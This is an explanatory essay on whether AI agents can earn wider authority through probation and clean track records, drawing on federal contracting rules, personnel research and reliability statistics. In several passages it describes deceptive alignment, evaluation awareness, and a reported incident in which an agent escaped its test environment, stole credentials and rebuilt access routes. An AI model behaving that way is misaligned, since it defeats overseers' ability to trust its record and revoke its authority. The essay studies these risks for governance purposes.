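# Can AI agents earn wider authority the way employees do? Probation, track records and promotion

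## How organizations extend authority, and the argument for doing the same with AI agents

Organizations rarely give new employees all the authority they may eventually have in a job. They start with a trial period, watch the employee's work, and grant more authority as the employee builds a track record. Companies and governments now face a similar decision about AI agents, software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions such as sending messages, changing records or paying out money. Some engineers, vendors and policy writers want agents to earn authority the way employees do.

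Suppose a trainee joins the contracting staff of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs communications and computing for the US military. In her first months she can open contract files but not change them. Later she drafts documents, and a supervisor reads each one before it goes out. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14284* (2025), her first year is a probationary period, as it is in most permanent federal jobs filled by open competition. She has to show that keeping her serves the public interest, and her job ends automatically unless the agency certifies this in the last 30 days of that year.

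Signing authority comes next, and DISA's *5801.603-1 General* sets out the steps. After one year of contracting experience, some training and a 30-question test, she can qualify to sign contracts up to the "simplified acquisition threshold", below which federal buyers may use shorter procedures. With two years of experience and a professional certificate, she can qualify for a limit of $1 million, $5 million or $10 million. With a 50-question test instead of the shorter one, the limit can be anything from $25 million to $500 million. Unlimited authority requires four years of experience, a test and an appearance before a review board.

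The Federal Highway Administration's *Contracting Officer Warrant Program* (2008), an order in force until 2017, denied even a qualified candidate a warrant (the written appointment to sign contracts) unless the office could show that it needed another signatory. The dollar limit had to be the lowest that the assigned work allowed. A manager could end the warrant at any time for poor performance or an ethics violation, or simply because the holder had moved to a post that did not require one.

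Software companies treat computer access in much the same way. *When the Intern Deploys an Agent on Day One* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineering blog post, describes the usual sequence for a new engineer, who gets permission first to read, then to write in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm), and then to change the live system once probation is over. According to the post, these steps are meant to limit the damage from a single mistake, not to signal distrust of the newcomer, because an inexperienced person's mistake in a live system can be very expensive.

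### Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability, authority and autonomy tend to grow together in a career like the trainee's, and discussions of AI agents often conflate them. *Capability* is what an agent can do. *Authority* is which systems, money and data its owner lets it use, and which decisions its owner lets it make. *Autonomy* is how far it may use that authority without a person approving each action.

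Capability, authority and autonomy can each change while the other two stay fixed. In an example from another post on tianpan.co (2026), an agent handles customer refunds, and its limit rises from $50 to $100 to $200 as its record grows. Suppose the limit is $50 and a clerk approves every refund. If the company switches to a stronger model but keeps the limit and the clerk's approval, only the agent's capability changes. If it raises the limit to $100 but keeps the model and the clerk's approval, only the agent's authority changes. If the clerk stops approving each refund and instead reads a log at the end of the week, only the agent's autonomy increases.

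*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the most detailed treatment of autonomy as a separate setting. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes it from "agency", the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

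Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, named after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they vary only the level. The computer-using model, its tools (web browsing, code execution, document writing and screen control) and the computer stay the same, and so does the request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps |
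|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent offers search terms, summaries and code completions | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | The user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works for long stretches, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
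| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and comes back only for obstacles, such as a missing password, or for consequential actions | The user approves or refuses, and can list beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report and works around obstacles by itself | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The gap between the top two levels can be smaller than it looks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" carries about the same risk as one that needs no click. Users who lose interest approve things carelessly, and the essay leaves open how a misaligned agent (one acting against its user's intent) might exploit that. So an agent's autonomy can grow in practice without anyone deciding to extend it. The essay's proposed way of measuring autonomy also separates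 it from capability less clearly than its definition does. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs rather than how much its designers make it ask for.

### Records, promotions and copies

*Graduated authority* is authority that an organization grants in steps, each depending on conduct at the previous one. *Probation* is a trial period at the start of a job, with closer supervision and easier dismissal. A *track record* is a record of how past work turned out and how closely anyone checked it. If a clerk approved each of an agent's 500 refunds, those refunds are poor evidence of what the agent would do without the clerk. A *clean record* has no failures of the kind that matters for the decision at hand, so a bookkeeper who is often late can still have a clean record on theft. *Promotion* here means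 deliberately widening authority, and *demotion* means deliberately narrowing it, whether or not title or pay changes.

There is little doubt about which person a track record belongs to, but saying what an AI agent's record belongs to requires three more terms. A *model version* is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An update produces a new version. An *instance* is one running copy of a version, and it usually starts without any memory of what other copies have done. An *agent configuration* is the version together with its instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software. A retailer might run forty instances of one configuration on a busy afternoon. If it then rewrites the instructions, it has a new configuration of the same model version.

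*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, for one set of technical specifications and one environment. Because changes to either can alter the agent's behavior, a new model, prompt, tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply for renewal, with a faster review for minor updates.

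### Why the rule for granting power matters

How organizations hand out authority matters especially to people who regard AI as a normal technology, because they would reduce its risks mainly by limiting its power. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), argues that AI resembles electricity or the internet. Its effects arrive through gradual adoption, and people can control it by largely familiar means. The paper separates capability from power, which it defines as "the ability to modify one's environment". People would lose control only if rising capability gave AI systems more power and those systems then acted against human interests. Those who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) doubt that anyone can keep highly capable systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment, the effort to make even very powerful systems act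 as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on withholding power, through measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", the security principle that a user or program gets only the access its task requires.

They also expect organizations, without much prompting, to require that a system perform reliably in less critical settings before it makes consequential decisions. A system that took commands absurdly literally would fail at that stage. They discuss deceptive alignment too, in which a system behaves well during evaluation and early deployment but does harm once it has enough power. They call this an important engineering problem for developers to address before and during deployment. But in this case good performance in minor settings would mislead organizations, because that performance is how the system gets its power.

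Some practitioners deny that organizations proceed this carefully. The newsletter writer shyanming complains in *Earned, Not Configured* that firms give new hires a probation period and small assignments, while somebody under deadline writes an agent's permissions into a settings file and moves on. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, claims in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* that most teams choose between full access and read-only access. Neither source is a survey. The newsletter offers an impression, and AWS sells a platform for building agents. Still, both describe a different starting point from the one the normal-technology view assumes. Written schemes for promoting agents now exist, and a pilot in Utah is extending an AI system's authority over prescription renewals in stages.

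A capable agent can also gain power that nobody granted. In a FedScoop opinion piece, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the behavioral scientist Gleb Tsipursky describes a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent being evaluated for its hacking ability escaped its test environment, stole credentials and took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Limits on an agent's authority restrain its power only while the barriers that enforce them hold, so agents that are better at hacking need stronger barriers. Tsipursky himself concludes that federal agencies should ask what authority they are giving a system "and what evidence justifies that authority".

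A track record is one candidate for that evidence, partly because months of recorded work could help show how reliable an agent is, which ordinary capability tests leave out. Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined other researchers in proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

### The argument in seven premises

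The case for promoting agents on their records is that an agent that has done well with its current authority will do well with more. This follows only if seven things are true, or nearly so.

1. **Past conduct predicts later conduct.** Every probation period assumes this. It is uncertain for people, who fall ill, run into debt, get bored or acquire a worse manager.

2. **A record shows good disposition as well as skill.** This is weak for people. Under FAR's *1.603-2 Selection*, part of the rulebook for US government purchasing, an official who appoints a contracting officer must consider "judgment, character, and reputation" along with experience and training. Yet all five of the rule's examples of selection criteria concern experience, education, knowledge or coursework. An honest buyer and a dishonest one who is waiting for a larger contract can have identical files.

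3. **The agent that earned the record is the one that will use the authority.** For people this is so secure that hardly anyone states it. The order at FHWA came close: a warrant holder could not pass the authority to a colleague, even while on leave. With an AI agent, the version, the instance and the configuration can each change between the record and the promotion.

4. **The next role resembles the last.** When it does not, the result is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which a record was made and those in which someone relies on it. The premise is weak for people, and federal rules treat it that way. Under the White House order, earlier service counts toward probation only in the same agency and the same line of work, and first-time supervisors serve a new probationary period however well they did before.

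5. **What kept conduct good will keep acting.** Employees have wages, reputations and criminal law to think about, and also *career concerns*, the motive to work well now because others will infer one's quality and reward it later. That last motive fades for someone about to retire. An agent's conduct may depend on its training, its instructions and the clerk who checks its work, and a promotion may well remove the clerk.

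6. **The agent is not behaving well only to be promoted.** Ambitious employees do this too, and their managers cannot read minds, so the premise is weak for people. In an AI agent the counterpart is deceptive alignment. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested, could produce a similar record with no long-term plan behind it.

7. **Overseers can see failures and take authority back.** Human organizations often manage neither. The White House order complains that agencies kept and tenured poor performers whom probation should have screened out, though its purpose was to make dismissal easier and it had reason to stress the point. Revocation also has limits. FHWA could end a warrant at any time but never retroactively, which presumably left the contracts already signed in force. At Hugging Face, by Tsipursky's account, the agent kept rebuilding its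 routes in as defenders cut them off.

The argument depends more heavily on each premise when the stakes are higher. A company can let an agent issue $50 refunds while knowing little about its disposition, provided the company can absorb a wrong refund and will notice it within a day. If the agent is allowed to delete customer records or commit $10 million, the company may not discover a mistake until it is too late. The decision then depends on what the company can infer from the agent's record about its disposition, its motives and how it handles that kind of work.

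Organizations promote people every day on weak grounds, so a defender of promotion can argue that the evidence for agents need only be about as good. That comparison is also open to dispute. Organizations do not rely on the record alone when they promote people. DISA adds tests and a review board, and courts, colleagues and the employee's own stake in keeping the job provide further checks. Mistakes about agents can also spread further, because a manager who misjudges one trainee has one bad contracting officer, whereas a company that misjudges a configuration has the same fault in every instance it runs.

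The premises about lasting causes and hidden motives are hard to test separately. Good conduct may come from a stable disposition, from being monitored, or from the prospect of promotion, and all three would produce the same clean record until the promotion decision. After the promotion, a stable disposition would remain, monitoring might not, and the prospect of promotion would last as long as a further promotion was possible.

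## Probation: does early performance predict later conduct?

Probation allows *sorting*, because the employer watches people work and learns who is good at the job, and it provides an *incentive*, because people who are easy to dismiss have a reason to behave. Only sorting helps predict later conduct. If a new bookkeeper arrives on time because she is punctual, her first six months are evidence about her tenth year. But if she arrives on time because she could easily be dismissed, those months are evidence only of how she behaves under a threat that ends with probation.

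Both bookkeepers have the same attendance record. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow people long after the trial or find a date when the threat of dismissal ended.

### How well a trial period forecasts

Psychologists rate a hiring method by its *validity*, the correlation between people's scores on the method and how well they later do the job. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 would mean they predict it perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarizes 85 years of research on 19 methods. One of them, the "job tryout", is probation used for selection. The employer hires people with little screening, watches their work for six to eight months, and dismisses anyone who falls short of a standard set beforehand.

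Schmidt and Hunter give the tryout a validity of .44. The figure is .54 for work samples, in which an applicant does part of the job (repairing faulty electric motors, for example), .51 for tests of general mental ability, and .18 for years of experience. Months of observation therefore predict somewhat less well than a mental test that costs far less.

Suppose a firm takes on 100 clerks and keeps the 50 with the best trial reviews. If the reviews have a validity of .44 and performance follows the usual bell curve, about 32 of those 50 will turn out better than the median of the original 100, compared with 25 if the firm picked at random. About two of the ten worst clerks will also be among the 50. If the validity were .33, the firm would keep about 30 of the above-median clerks and nearly three of the ten worst.

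Selecting workers by a trial with a validity of .44 can still bring a good financial return. Schmidt and Hunter's formula multiplies the validity by the standard deviation of performance in dollars (how widely workers differ in the value of what they produce) and by the average trial score of those selected, in standard deviations above the mean. For a job that pays $40,000, they put the standard deviation of performance at $16,000 or more. If a firm selects the better half of a group, their average score is about 0.8 standard deviations above the group's mean. The gain over random choice is then .44 × $16,000 × 0.8, or roughly $5,600 per person per year, before the considerable cost of the trial. This average gain is useful to a firm that makes many such decisions and can tolerate a few poor clerks, but much less useful to one deciding who may sign for $10 million.

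Later research lowered most of these validities. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that their field, themselves included, had long overcorrected for *range restriction*. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees all have similar scores, and the correlation between scores and job performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. But most studies tested existing employees whom the firm had hired by some other method. Their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so the correlations needed little adjustment.

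The effect on mental ability tests was large. In the studies behind the old figure of .51, the average raw correlation was .28. Allowing for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to .36, and the range correction raised it another 42 percent, to .51. Sackett and colleagues estimate .31 from a wider set of studies. They also lower the estimate for structured interviews, which put the same planned questions to every applicant, from .51 to .42.

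The figure for work samples drops from .54 to .33, but for a different reason. The old figure had no range correction, and the new one comes from a more recent collection of 54 studies. The revised estimates omit job tryouts because Sackett and colleagues had too little information about them. The .44 for job tryouts comes from *Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984), which averaged only 20 correlations. It also had no range correction, so the main criticism of the old figures does not apply to it. Better data might still change it, as happened with work samples.

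Teaching allows a closer look at early performance because schools can estimate a teacher's "value-added", the gain in students' test scores beyond what would be expected of those students. *Do First Impressions Matter?* (Atteberry, Loeb and Wyckoff, 2015) examined teachers' first five years and found that early performance predicted later performance far better than the teacher characteristics researchers usually measure. The predictions were strongest at the extremes.

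The economist Tim Sass used these New York findings to calculate the effect of dismissing the 10 percent of teachers with the lowest value-added scores after two years, Education Week reported in 2013. Principals would remove 30 percent of the teachers who would rate as least effective in year five, and none of those who would eventually reach the top 10 percent. That is impressive for such a blunt rule, though it would miss 70 percent of the eventual weakest teachers. Wyckoff himself did not think the study should justify firing anyone.

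### Why a forecast weakens with time

An early rating predicts an employee's performance next year better than it predicts performance ten years later. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis of job performance ratings, found that the correlation between two measurements of performance shrinks as the time between them grows, but levels off above zero. It estimated the stability of performance over one year at between .67 and .85.

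Economists who study how employers learn about workers first assumed that a worker's productivity is fixed and that the employer starts with a rough guess of it, then improves the guess. Altonji and Pierret (2001) and Lange (2007) tested this with aptitude test scores that researchers could see but employers presumably could not. As workers gained experience, their wages matched the scores more closely, as they would if employers were gradually learning what the test had measured.

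Kahn and Lange (2010), in *Employer Learning, Productivity and the Earnings Distribution*, point out that this method relies on a score from before someone's first job, which doesn't measure how that person changes afterward. They instead used 20 years of annual pay and performance ratings for managers at one US service firm. If productivity is fixed, pay should at first match past ratings better than future ones, because the firm has seen only past performance. The gap should then close as the firm learns how productive each manager is. Pay did match past ratings better, but the gap was no smaller among experienced managers.

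Kahn and Lange conclude that the firm was learning about "a moving target". In their model, a manager's productivity each year (on a logarithmic scale) equals last year's productivity, plus a personal rate of growth, plus a random change, which they suggest could come from illness or from new tasks that require different skills. They estimate that these managers differed little in productivity at the start of their careers, and that the firm was already well informed about their skills. Much of the later difference between them came from changes that had not happened yet, so no probation period could have revealed it.

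A simplified version of the model, without the personal growth rates, shows how quickly a forecast can lose accuracy. Suppose that productivity among new managers has a variance of 1, and that each year adds an independent random change with a variance of 0.25. Total variance is then 1.25 after one year, 2 after four years and 4 after twelve. The correlation between starting and later productivity is the square root of the ratio of starting variance to later variance, which is .89 after one year, .71 after four and .50 after twelve. The correlation falls even though the early measurement was accurate, because a growing share of the differences between managers arose after it. In this version the correlation would eventually approach zero. In the meta-analysis it levels off above zero, which suggests that some part of how people work does last.

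Ratings also add noise. The correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers' overall performance is only about .52, according to *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*. If the correlation stayed at .52 throughout and a different supervisor did each rating, the correlations in the example would fall to about .46, .37 and .26.

Supervisors may also account for some of the apparent success of short-range forecasts. At the firm that Kahn and Lange studied, ratings in neighboring years correlated at about .6, which they attribute partly to habit. The same manager may rate the same person for several years and avoid a change that would need explaining. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2017) estimates that one year under a supervisor who rates high rather than low raises a typical worker's lifetime earnings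 by the equivalent of 6 to 12 percent of a year's salary. Generous raters also ran teams that did better on objective measures, so some of the difference reflects good management.

How well an early rating predicts also depends on the outcome it is meant to predict. Hunter and Hunter describe a study of 140 managers whose supervisors rated both their current performance and their potential for promotion. Three years later, the performance ratings correlated at .38 with new performance ratings, but at .06 with the grade the managers had reached. The ratings of potential correlated at .51 with new ratings of potential, but at .08 with performance. One explanation is that supervisors and senior managers had the same idea of what makes a good manager. An organization that checks its promotion decisions by counting later promotions may therefore be measuring only how much its managers agree with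 each other.

### What happened when probation ended at an Italian bank

All these studies measure performance, usually as a supervisor judges it, and most of them don't vary the incentive to perform. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) uses data from a large Italian bank where the incentive changed on a known date. The bank hired 545 men and 313 women for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. It could dismiss them at will for the first twelve weeks, after which the law protected them. The study had weekly attendance data for each employee's first year, so it could compare the same people before and after they gained protection.

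Absence rose once the protection began, particularly among men. In an earlier version of the paper, Ichino and Riphahn (2001) reported that days of absence per week more than doubled.

A new employee might also start to miss more days for other reasons. Someone who came in every day to build a reputation could ease off as that reputation became established. A newcomer could also learn, by watching colleagues, how many sick days people in the office consider normal. Riphahn and Ichino argue that either process would make absence rise smoothly with time in the job. They observed a sudden jump when probation ended, which job protection explains better.

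This was a change in conduct, since employees' ability to come to work would not have suddenly fallen in the thirteenth week. A change in who worked there can't easily explain it either, because if the bank dismissed some frequent absentees during probation, that would have lowered later absence. But the employees were not necessarily shirking. Some may have come to work ill while they were easy to dismiss, then sensibly stayed home when ill once their jobs were secure.

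The motive makes little difference to a manager making a forecast. Anyone who projected the first twelve weeks forward would have expected less than half the absence that followed. The ranking of employees could still have held. If everyone's absence doubled, the people who missed the most days during probation would still miss the most afterward, and the manager would have ranked them correctly while badly underestimating each person's absence. A correct ranking is enough for a bank choosing between two clerks, but a bank deciding whether to stop checking a clerk's work needs to know how reliable that clerk will be.

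### Dismissal and the law

Sorting also requires dismissing the people who fail. Schmidt and Hunter say that, in their experience, supervisors are reluctant to dismiss marginal performers. Many avoid the unpleasantness by gradually lowering the standard, which destroys the value of the trial because passing means very little if almost everybody passes.

Since the White House order of April 2025, a federal employee on probation loses her job unless her agency signs a certificate to keep her, whereas previously she stayed if her supervisor let the deadline pass. The change does not guarantee better decisions about whom to keep, because a supervisor who dislikes confrontation can still sign the certificate, and a good employee can lose her job because of a misplaced form.

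Britain, by contrast, is shortening the wait for protection against unfair dismissal from two years to six months, starting in January 2027, under the Employment Rights Act 2025. Six months is at the short end of the tryouts that Schmidt and Hunter describe. British employers will have less time to judge employees while dismissal is easy, but they will see sooner how employees behave once dismissal is harder.

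### Bad records and clean records

People deciding how much authority to grant often worry more about misconduct than mediocre work. The economists Egan, Matvos and Seru examined the records of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Good Authority's *This is how unethical financial advisers can get away with it* reports that nearly half of the advisers disciplined by their firms or regulators left their jobs within a year, and those who found new jobs went to firms that paid less. Yet about three-quarters stayed in the industry. They were five times as likely as other advisers to face discipline again.

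Good Authority offers two explanations. These advisers may be more dishonest than others and go on cheating wherever they work, in which case the bad record identifies them. Or they may have had little reason to behave once they lost their good name. If so, the discipline itself changed their incentives, and a different punishment might have led to different conduct. The employer may also matter, since at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent of advisers had a record.

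Whatever the cause, a bad record raises an adviser's estimated risk of new misconduct much more than a clean record lowers it. In the study, the 7 percent of advisers with a record have about five times the average risk, so they account for about 35 percent of new misconduct. The other 93 percent account for the remaining 65 percent because there are so many of them, although their risk is about 30 percent below average.

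That calculation counts only detected misconduct. An adviser who cheats clients too trusting to complain has a clean record, and so does one who has never handled an account worth stealing from. A misconduct finding usually means that someone checked, but a record can be clean because nobody did. The next section covers sample size, including how many clean cases it takes to make up for this.

### What could carry over to AI agents

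The validity figures cannot be applied to agents, because a correlation of .44 describes differences among people, and forty instances of one agent configuration do not differ from one another as forty new clerks do. To produce a comparable figure for agents, someone would have to put many different configurations through the same trial, promote them regardless of their results, and record how each performed later. The reasoning behind the figures is still relevant. A company that promotes the agents with the best trial results will also promote some of the worst, and the average performance of the promoted agents can look excellent even so.

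A fixed model version does not fall ill, get bored or go through changes in its personal life, so within one configuration its performance should show less of the random drift that Kahn and Lange found in managers. The other cause they suggest, a change of tasks, applies fully to agents, as does the influence of the rater. If one department's clerk approves refunds that another department's clerk would question, the same agent will have a different record in each department because the clerks differ.

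The bank example is harder to apply to agents. The bank's employees understood that they could lose their jobs during the first twelve weeks but probably not afterward. An agent may not have this concern, but it may still behave differently once a promotion removes the clerk who approves its payments. A company can check for this more directly than the bank could, because it can run the same agent configuration on the same tasks many times, keep the clerk in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and compare the payments the agent proposes. The comparison fails if the agent recognizes the runs without a clerk as a test and behaves accordingly.

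The difference between bad records and clean ones should carry over to agents as well, at least where serious failures are rare and some go undetected. But one of the two explanations for repeat misconduct, that a lost reputation leads to recklessness, doesn't apply to an agent that starts each task without memory of the last. A second failure by such an agent therefore points more clearly to a fault in its configuration. The company can try to correct that fault, which it can rarely do with a dishonest adviser, but it then has to decide whether the bad record still applies to the corrected agent.

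Supervisors may find it easier to demote software than to dismiss a colleague, since they don't have to give anyone bad news. But a company that has rebuilt a department around an agent will have other reasons to delay a demotion. Companies could easily copy the federal order's change of default by having the agent's wider access expire on a fixed date unless a named person certifies that it should continue.

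## How much a clean track record proves

An agent with no recorded failures may be very reliable, or it may not have done enough work to fail yet. One can calculate how much work is enough if the tasks are independent trials, meaning that each has the same chance of failure and the result of one does not affect the next.

### The limit that a clean record sets

Suppose an agent fails at a fraction p of its tasks. It succeeds at any one task with probability 1 − p, and at n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails one task in ten will still get through 20 tasks without a failure about 12 percent of the time, so 20 clean tasks are weak evidence against a failure rate of 10 percent. To find the rate that they do count strongly against, statisticians usually treat anything with less than a 5 percent chance as too unlikely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for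 p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any failure rate above this limit, a clean record of n tasks would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 tasks the limit is close to 3/n.

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) would require at least 20 sessions before software could recommend more authority for an agent. If all 20 are clean, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The threshold in Utah's prescription pilot is 250 cases, which lowers the limit to about 1.2 percent if all are clean. Supporting a claim that an agent fails no more than once in a million tasks takes roughly 3 million clean ones.

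The actual failure rate could be far below the limit. The limit can also mislead a company that tries many agents and keeps the best. If 20 agents each fail on 14 percent of tasks, one of them should complete 20 tasks without a failure by luck, and the company will promote that one.

Whether a limit of 1.2 percent is good enough depends on the cost of a failure. If the worst an agent can do is waste a $50 refund, 250 clean cases limit the expected loss to about 60 cents per refund. If a failure would cost $10 million, the same record limits the expected loss only to about $120,000 per decision. Lowering that to 60 cents would take about 50 million clean cases.

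All of this assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. If checks catch only a fraction d of failures, the limit rises to about 3/(dn), so a company that catches one failure in ten needs ten times as many clean cases to reach the same limit. If the checks always miss a certain kind of failure, no number of clean cases can show that it is rare.

### The chance of another clean run

Managers usually want to know how likely the agent is to keep succeeding. Estimating this with Bayesian statistics requires a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible success rate seemed before the agent did any work. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely.

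Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n successes in a row is 1/(n+1), and the chance of n+m in a row is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m tasks all succeed, given that the first n did:

(n+1)/(n+m+1)

After 250 clean cases, the next case has a 99.6 percent chance of success. But the chance that the next 250 all succeed is 251/501, or about even. If the company lets the agent handle the next 10,000 cases, the chance that they all succeed is only about 2.5 percent.

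The same pattern holds for software that runs continuously. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for some number of hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing.

Nobody starts with as little information as a uniform prior assumes. That prior gives a new agent an even chance of failing its first task, and a company that expected this would not have deployed it. A more favorable prior produces a more favorable forecast, but much of the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the record. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only a thousand, must essentially hold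 that belief before the test begins.

A record of 250 clean cases is strong evidence that an agent is not bad, but it hardly helps to distinguish a good agent from an excellent one. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that an agent never fails and that it fails once in 50 cases. An agent that fails once in 50 cases would rarely produce 250 clean ones, so after seeing them the manager should be more than 99 percent confident that the agent never fails. Now suppose the alternative is an agent that fails once in 10,000 cases. It would produce the same clean record about 97.5 percent of the time, so the manager's confidence should rise only from 50 percent to 50.6 percent. The difference between an agent that never fails and one that rarely does matters most when a single failure would be a disaster.

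### Why rare, severe failures escape the record

Engineers met this problem when they began putting software in control of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years. An observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give even odds that the next billion would also be free of failure.

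Testing more copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. One copy would take about 1.14 million years to run that many hours, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years.

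Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove those early, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

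Littlewood and Strigini suggest, among other things, designing the system around such software so that safety does not depend on extreme reliability in one component. British nuclear guidance at the time was to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed, which pushed engineers to add separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a spending cap or a delay before payment that still works when the agent fails.

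Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stood by their basic message. They also corrected readers who had taken it as a fixed numerical limit on what can be shown about software. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

Cars are a useful test of that because serious crashes are rare per mile but people drive many miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving fleet was no worse, its owner would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

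That calculation assumes no deaths, but even good cars will eventually be involved in one. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20 percent. A fleet that matched human drivers would need about 8.8 billion miles, during which 96 people could be expected to die. The hundred test cars would take about 400 years to drive that far. Lower death rates take even more miles to measure, because there are fewer deaths to count. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

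### Waymo's 271 million miles

At the time of Kalra and Paddock's report, Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver in the car to correct mistakes. This record therefore doesn't have the weakness of a refund agent's record compiled while a clerk supervised it.

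The evidence is strong for injuries in general. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 it estimates human drivers would have had in the same areas. That comparison is based on roughly 180 crashes. Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

Waymo says it had 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 percent. That works out at about three crashes instead of 58. Luck could have lowered such a small count, but it cannot plausibly explain the gap, because the 95 percent upper limit for a count of three is only about eight.

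Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of their threshold of 275 million miles.

Waymo reports no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and describes each result as a 100 percent reduction. How much each zero proves depends on the number of miles driven, and the rule of 3/n gives very different upper limits on the crash rate for the three cities.

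| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit on Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | about 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | about 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | about 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The limit is well below the human rate in Los Angeles, just below it in Austin, and above it in Atlanta. Drivers no better than the human average would have had about a 15 percent chance of covering the same distance as in Atlanta without a serious crash. Atlanta may well be as safe as Los Angeles, but its record is not yet enough to show it.

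Waymo also has an interest in the result, and its figures for human drivers are estimates. It builds them from police reports, leaves out freeways, adjusts for where its cars drive within each city and, for injury crashes, allows for the 32 percent that people never report. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the main finding. It compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities and years. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. In Austin, they had 4 percent more crashes of that second kind, though the institute called the sample relatively small.

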